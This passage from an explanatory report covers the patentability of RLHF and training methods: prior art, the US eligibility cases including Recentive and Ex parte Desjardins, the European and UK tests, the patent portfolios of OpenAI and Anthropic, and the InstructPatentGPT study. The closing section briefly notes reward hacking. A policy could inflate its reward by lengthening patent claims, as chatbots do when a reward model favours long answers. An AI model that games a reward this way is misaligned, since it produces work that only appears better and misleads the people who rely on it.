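| Generating text with a temperature or nucleus sampling setting, which control how random the output is | Ziegler and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* compared several settings |
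| Taking new instructions and replacing part of the output | Not part of the training procedures |
| Aligning the model on its output by machine learning | Disclosed in 2019, 2020 and 2022 |
| Repeated training with a measure of results and labelled or demonstration data | Disclosed in 2020 and 2022 |

The papers disclose the alignment steps well before the priority date, but not the whole sequence of generating text and then editing it according to new instructions. On this reading, none of them alone shows that claim 10 lacks novelty. An obviousness argument would need another source for the editing steps and a reason to combine it with RLHF.

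Some of the closest candidates for prior art are OpenAI's own. The company announced editing and insertion features for GPT-3 on 15 March 2022, 364 days before it filed for the patent, and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Both fall within the US grace period, so they would not count as prior art there if the relevant material came from the patent's inventors. They would count in Europe against an application with the same priority date. Another company's editing tool from before March 2023 would generally count in both places.

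The claim's broad language could help a challenger, because a term with few limits can match more prior art as well as cover more products. In the comments on the IPKat post, one reader objected that the claim never specifies what the "user instructions" are.

The patent's reference list contains 18 patent documents, an illustrated web guide to GPT-2 and an international search report, but none of the RLHF papers. A challenger could therefore present papers that are not on the list. The challenger would still need clear and convincing evidence to overturn the patent, because US courts presume that a granted patent is valid.

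## What can still be patented, and who holds patents

The basic RLHF procedure can't be patented now because earlier publications describe it, but an improvement to it may still be new and not obvious. US law also requires eligibility, which depends on the kind of thing a claim covers. Section 101 of the patent statute allows patents on processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter. Courts exclude laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. Training a language model is a process, but most of its steps are calculations, and courts treat mathematics as an abstract idea.

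### Abstract ideas and technical improvements

US courts apply a two-step test from *Alice v. CLS Bank*, a 2014 Supreme Court case. A judge first decides whether the claim as a whole is about an abstract idea. If it is, the judge looks for an "inventive concept" that makes the claim significantly more than the idea itself. Running the idea on an ordinary computer does not count as an inventive concept.

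Software can pass this test when it improves the technology itself. In *McRO v. Bandai Namco* (2016), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, upheld a method of animating lips to match speech. Animators had done this by judgement, while the claimed method used rules based on the sequence and timing of speech sounds to set the shape of the face. The law firm Sterne Kessler, in *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning*, stresses that the rules worked differently from a human animator and that competitors could still use other rules.

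### Recentive and the rulings that followed

The Federal Circuit first applied the test to machine learning patents in April 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*. Recentive's patents used machine learning to schedule live events and choose which programmes television stations would show. Recentive pointed out that its models were retrained as new data arrived. The court replied that all machine learning involves repeated training and adjustment, and that using a known method in a new field does not make the method eligible for a patent.

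The ruling covers only patents that apply "generic machine learning to new data environments" and disclose no improvement to the models, as quoted in IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear Recentive's appeal in December 2025.

The Federal Circuit extended this reasoning to images in *Dental Monitoring SAS v. Align Technology, Inc.* in July 2026. In the patented method, a patient wearing a dental aligner takes a photograph with a phone, and a neural network estimates the gap between the aligner and each tooth. One claim required training on more than 1,000 labelled images of teeth. The court held that training a model on particular data is a normal part of machine learning, so this requirement did not make the claim patentable.

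Two drafting choices hurt the patent owner. According to the patents, the network could be one of several existing ones, including some from Google and Microsoft, which made it easy to call the network generic. The company also argued that its method was more precise than an orthodontist, but the claim did not require that precision. The decision is nonprecedential, so it does not bind later panels.

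In February 2026, the same court also ruled for Amazon against the owner of a machine learning patent, as Law360's *Federal Circuit Finds Another AI Patent Directed At Abstract Concepts* (2026) reports. The Supreme Court shows little sign of intervening. On 16 November 2026, it denied two more petitions about the patent eligibility of computer-related inventions, according to Brachmann's *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis* (2026).

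### DeepMind's claim in Ex parte Desjardins

The US patent office has become more willing than the courts to accept machine learning patents. Its leading decision concerns DeepMind's application to patent a method of training one model on several tasks in turn. Training on a second task often damages performance on the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. DeepMind's method estimates how important each parameter is to the first task, then penalises changes to the important ones while the model learns the second.

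Suppose the penalty for each parameter is its importance times the square of its change. If two parameters move by 0.5, one with importance 10 adds 2.5 to the penalty and one with importance 0.1 adds 0.025. Training therefore mostly changes the second parameter. The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar purpose, but it limits changes to the model's output probabilities instead of individual parameters.

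The examiner had rejected the claims only as obvious. In March 2025, the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, which hears appeals within the patent office, agreed and added an objection that the claims were an ineligible mathematical algorithm. In September, a review panel led by the office's director, John Squires, removed the second objection.

In *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025), the USPTO's Appeals Review Panel accepted that one step of the claim is a mathematical calculation. But the claim also requires adjusting the parameters to learn the new task while protecting performance on the old one, which the panel considered an improvement in how the model itself operates. The panel also credited the application's explanation that one model for several tasks needs less storage than several models. Squires warned against treating all machine learning as an unpatentable algorithm and wrote that examiners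 should focus on novelty, obviousness and the quality of the description.

In *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025), the Patent Trial and Appeal Board panel left the obviousness rejection in place, so its decision did not give DeepMind a patent. The examiner had combined five earlier documents, one of which measured the importance of a model's input features, such as facts about a user. DeepMind objected that an input is not a parameter. The Board answered that the application never defined "parameters", so the word could reasonably cover inputs. Anyone who trains neural networks would find this reading odd, and one of the three judges would have reversed the obviousness rejection. A clear definition in the application might have prevented the argument.

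### What the patent office now tells examiners

The patent office made *Desjardins* precedential on 4 November 2025, which means that its examiners and boards have to follow it. A month later, Kim (2025), in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, added the case to the examiners' manual. Kim, a deputy commissioner, tells examiners to check two things:

- The description must give enough detail for a skilled reader to recognise a technical improvement. Simply asserting one is not enough.
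- The claim must include the steps that produce the improvement, though it doesn't have to mention the benefit.

Examiners should also ask whether the claim covers a particular way of getting a result or only the idea of getting it. Kim says the changes are consistent with existing practice, but they have already affected appeals. Quinn Emanuel's *Post-Grant Patent Updates* (2026) reports that in *Ex parte Carmody*, decided in December 2025, the Board accepted claims to a machine learning system built from modules with defined training datasets.

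Courts don't have to follow the patent office. IPWatchdog's *Squires’ Application of Section 101 in Ex parte Desjardins Bodes Well* (2025) predicts that the decision will have little or no effect on federal court litigation. An applicant could therefore obtain a patent on a training method and lose it when first trying to enforce it. The two lines of cases do not directly contradict each other, because *Recentive* leaves open patents on improvements to the model, and the panel found such an improvement in DeepMind's claim. But the Federal Circuit might take a narrower view of what counts as an improvement.

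### The European and UK tests

The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and computer programs only "as such". A method that uses a computer avoids the exclusion, but when the European Patent Office decides whether the invention is obvious, it ignores any feature that does not help solve a technical problem. Under its guidelines, a machine learning algorithm counts if it serves a technical purpose, such as detecting an irregular heartbeat, or if it is designed around how the computer works internally. Classifying documents by their text alone is not a technical purpose, and by the same logic, making a chatbot's answers more tactful probably isn't either.

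The UK moved to a similar approach in February 2026, when its Supreme Court decided *Emotional Perception AI v Comptroller General of Patents*. The invention recommends music using a neural network trained to place tracks close together if people describe them in similar emotional terms. The court treated the network as a computer program but held that the claim was not to a program as such, because it also involved hardware. It sent the case back to the UK patent office to decide whether the invention met the other requirements.

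### Three sample claims

OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries already discloses every step of the basic RLHF procedure, so it hardly matters whether a claim to that procedure would count as patent-eligible subject matter. On eligibility, an applicant could cite *Desjardins* and argue that the training changes how the model operates, since the model becomes better at following instructions. A court might reply that each step is now standard machine learning.

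Suppose an applicant claims the same procedure for advice about sick animals, with vets making the comparisons. This claim is very close to those in *Recentive*. Requiring at least 10,000 comparisons from qualified vets would probably not help, given how the court treated the 1,000 dental images. The applicant would do better to claim a specific mechanism, such as a rule for correcting the reward when later blood tests contradict a vet's choice. That claim would resemble the lip-animation rules, although it would cover much less than the original claim.

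A claim to a specific saving in memory has the best chance of being eligible. RLHF normally keeps a frozen reference model in memory, which takes 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each. An applicant's program could instead store the original parameters once and put everything learned in training into a small additional set, which it switches off to get the reference model's probabilities. In *Desjardins*, reduced storage counted as a technical improvement, and this claim would state how the program achieves it. The EPO may also give the saving some weight if the design takes account of how the computer manages its memory.

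But this claim could fail in the same way as DeepMind's. Low-rank adaptation, a common method published in 2021, already freezes the original parameters and trains a small additional set. Switching that set off to recover the original model adds little to that method, so an examiner could well find the claim eligible but obvious.

A method that needs fewer human labels is harder to classify, because it saves people's time more than computing resources. The applicant's best argument is that the program trains the model differently. A claim to a particular selection rule would be stronger than a claim to "selecting the most informative comparisons", which would cover a result without a way to reach it. But the rule would have to differ from published ones, such as Asghari and colleagues' method of choosing pairs.

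### What OpenAI and Anthropic own

The most detailed public account of OpenAI's patents is *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) by PatentVest, a company that analyses patents for clients. It counts 69 patent families. OpenAI filed 49 of them itself and acquired 16 with the chip start-up Rain and 4 with the database start-up Rockset. OpenAI's own filings start in mid-2022 and mostly cover product features, such as editing text, generating video and operating a computer.

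A patent family normally groups all the filings on one invention, but PatentVest's list often counts US and international versions separately. PatentVest estimates that the 69 entries represent only 34 to 36 inventions. Of OpenAI's 49 filings, 26 are granted US patents, according to the codes at the end of the document numbers. The other 23 are applications, which nobody can enforce unless a patent office grants them.

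PatentVest concludes that OpenAI has no patents on model architecture, pretraining or alignment methods. Its own descriptions of individual filings suggest a less clear-cut picture:

| Filing | Status | Subject, according to PatentVest | Connection with RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| US2025274411A1 | Application | Reactions such as a thumbs-up or a heart, partly as training feedback | Users' reactions could supply the human judgements |
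| US2025200361A1 | Application | Reinforcement learning to decide which facts about a user to remember | Same kind of training, for one narrow decision |
| US12164548B1 | Granted | Training a model to answer with a chart, table or small app when that suits the request | Shapes the form of responses |
| US2024362421A1 | Application | Training a classifier to flag hateful, violent or sexual text | A safety tool, but not a reward model |

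One claim in OpenAI's text-editing patent, number 11,983,488, also includes an alignment step. PatentVest worked mainly from the descriptions rather than the claims, so the table can help a developer find claims to read but doesn't establish what OpenAI can stop anyone from doing. None of the four filings appears to cover the basic RLHF procedure, so the report's conclusion is reasonable as a broad description.

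Anthropic owns about 17 patent families, according to PatentVest, but filed only about one of them itself. That patent covers an agent that operates software through its normal interface. The oldest of the others came from IBM and predate Anthropic.

These figures cover two companies. A patent on training with human feedback could as easily belong to a large technology company, a university or a start-up, and DeepMind, another leading laboratory, has applied to patent a training method. A developer who wants to know whether a technique is free to use has to search for patent claims that cover it, whoever owns them.

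### Applications that nobody can see yet

Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after its earliest priority date, so in early December 2026, most applications with priority dates after early June 2025 were still unpublished. PatentVest's July 2026 report could show OpenAI's filings only up to about January 2025.

Some applications become public earlier because the patent office grants them quickly. Anthropic's patent on operating software has a priority date of 20 March 2024, and the office granted it on 12 August 2025, less than 17 months later. Others stay secret longer because an applicant who files only in the United States can ask the office not to publish the application unless it grants the patent.

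Because of this delay, a search cannot rule out recent applications. Suppose a company applied for a patent on a new way to train reward models in September 2025. Another developer that independently invents the same method and starts using it in October 2026 normally could not find the application until March 2027. If the office later grants a valid patent, the second developer may still have to stop using the method or pay for a licence.

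### Patenting, secrecy or publication

A patent protects an invention for about 20 years from the filing date, in exchange for a description that lets others reproduce it. A trade secret can last indefinitely but gives no protection against a competitor who discovers the same method independently. Publishing a method gives up exclusive rights but creates prior art.

Patents on training methods are hard to enforce because training happens in private. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, commenting on *Desjardins*, asks how an owner would detect infringement. If a company owned a valid patent on a new clipping rule for PPO, a model trained with the rule might write much the same answers as one trained without it, so testing a competitor's chatbot would reveal little. The owner would need other evidence, such as a technical report, published code or a former employee's account. Such a patent would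 be easiest to enforce against developers who publish their training methods.

Product features are easier to check. One OpenAI patent covers a way for a chatbot to find an outside service by reading a file at a standard web address, and anyone can see whether a service provides that file. PatentVest believes that, because of this difference, OpenAI patents what competitors can observe and keeps the rest secret.

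That may explain recent filings, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI never patented RLHF. OpenAI published all its main papers on the method before it first filed for patents. It may not have been seeking patents when it developed the method.

Another drawback of patents is that this field moves faster than the patent process. The claims in DeepMind's US application, filed on 18 January 2019, were still under rejection more than six and a half years later. In that time, RLHF went from early experiments on GPT-2 to standard practice. A patent can still be worth the wait if the method stays in use for a decade, or if the owner wants something to bargain with when a competitor sues.

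A company that keeps a method secret risks someone else patenting it. US law gives the company a defence if it can prove that it had begun using the method commercially in the United States at least a year before the other applicant's filing date. A developer who mainly wants to remain free to use a method can avoid this risk more cheaply by publishing it in detail.

### Patent grants as a training signal

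Patent examination also produces human judgements, and Lee (2024), in *InstructPatentGPT*, used them to train a language model to draft claims. The aim was to make the model more likely to write claims that an examiner would grant. Lee started with a 6-billion-parameter model pretrained only on patents, then followed the same three stages as InstructGPT. Compression allowed the training to run on a single consumer graphics card.

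The data came from US patents on AI and included only the first claim of each document. Lee trained the reward model using claims from granted patents as good examples and claims from published applications as bad ones. The machine learning portion contained 31,792 granted claims and 29,344 from applications. In other experiments, Lee replaced the reward model with a simple formula, such as one to make claims longer or shorter.

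The labels "granted" and "published application" are weak substitutes for an examiner's opinion. Lee matched applications to the resulting patents, so many of the bad examples are early versions of claims that the office later granted in amended form. The reward model may learn what claims look like after amendment without learning what made them acceptable. Length is an obvious clue, because applicants often add limits to a claim to get it past an examiner. In Lee's eight datasets, the granted claims were on average 53% to 74% longer than the application claims. A policy could therefore raise its reward by adding words, as chatbots do when a reward model favours long answers.

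The text of a claim also can't show whether the invention is new, since that depends on earlier documents that the reward model never received. The same claim might have deserved a patent in 2015 but not in 2023. Lee presents the work as a proof of concept and acknowledges that the feedback was limited and the generated text needs improvement.

Examiners' written rejections would be a better signal, because they identify the faulty claims and the relevant prior art. The US patent office has released data on 4.4 million official letters to applicants, but Lee could not use them because they covered different years from the patent data and did not include the text of the rejected claims. Even with that text, the model would learn to satisfy examiners, and courts in *Recentive* and *Dental Monitoring* struck down patents that examiners had approved.
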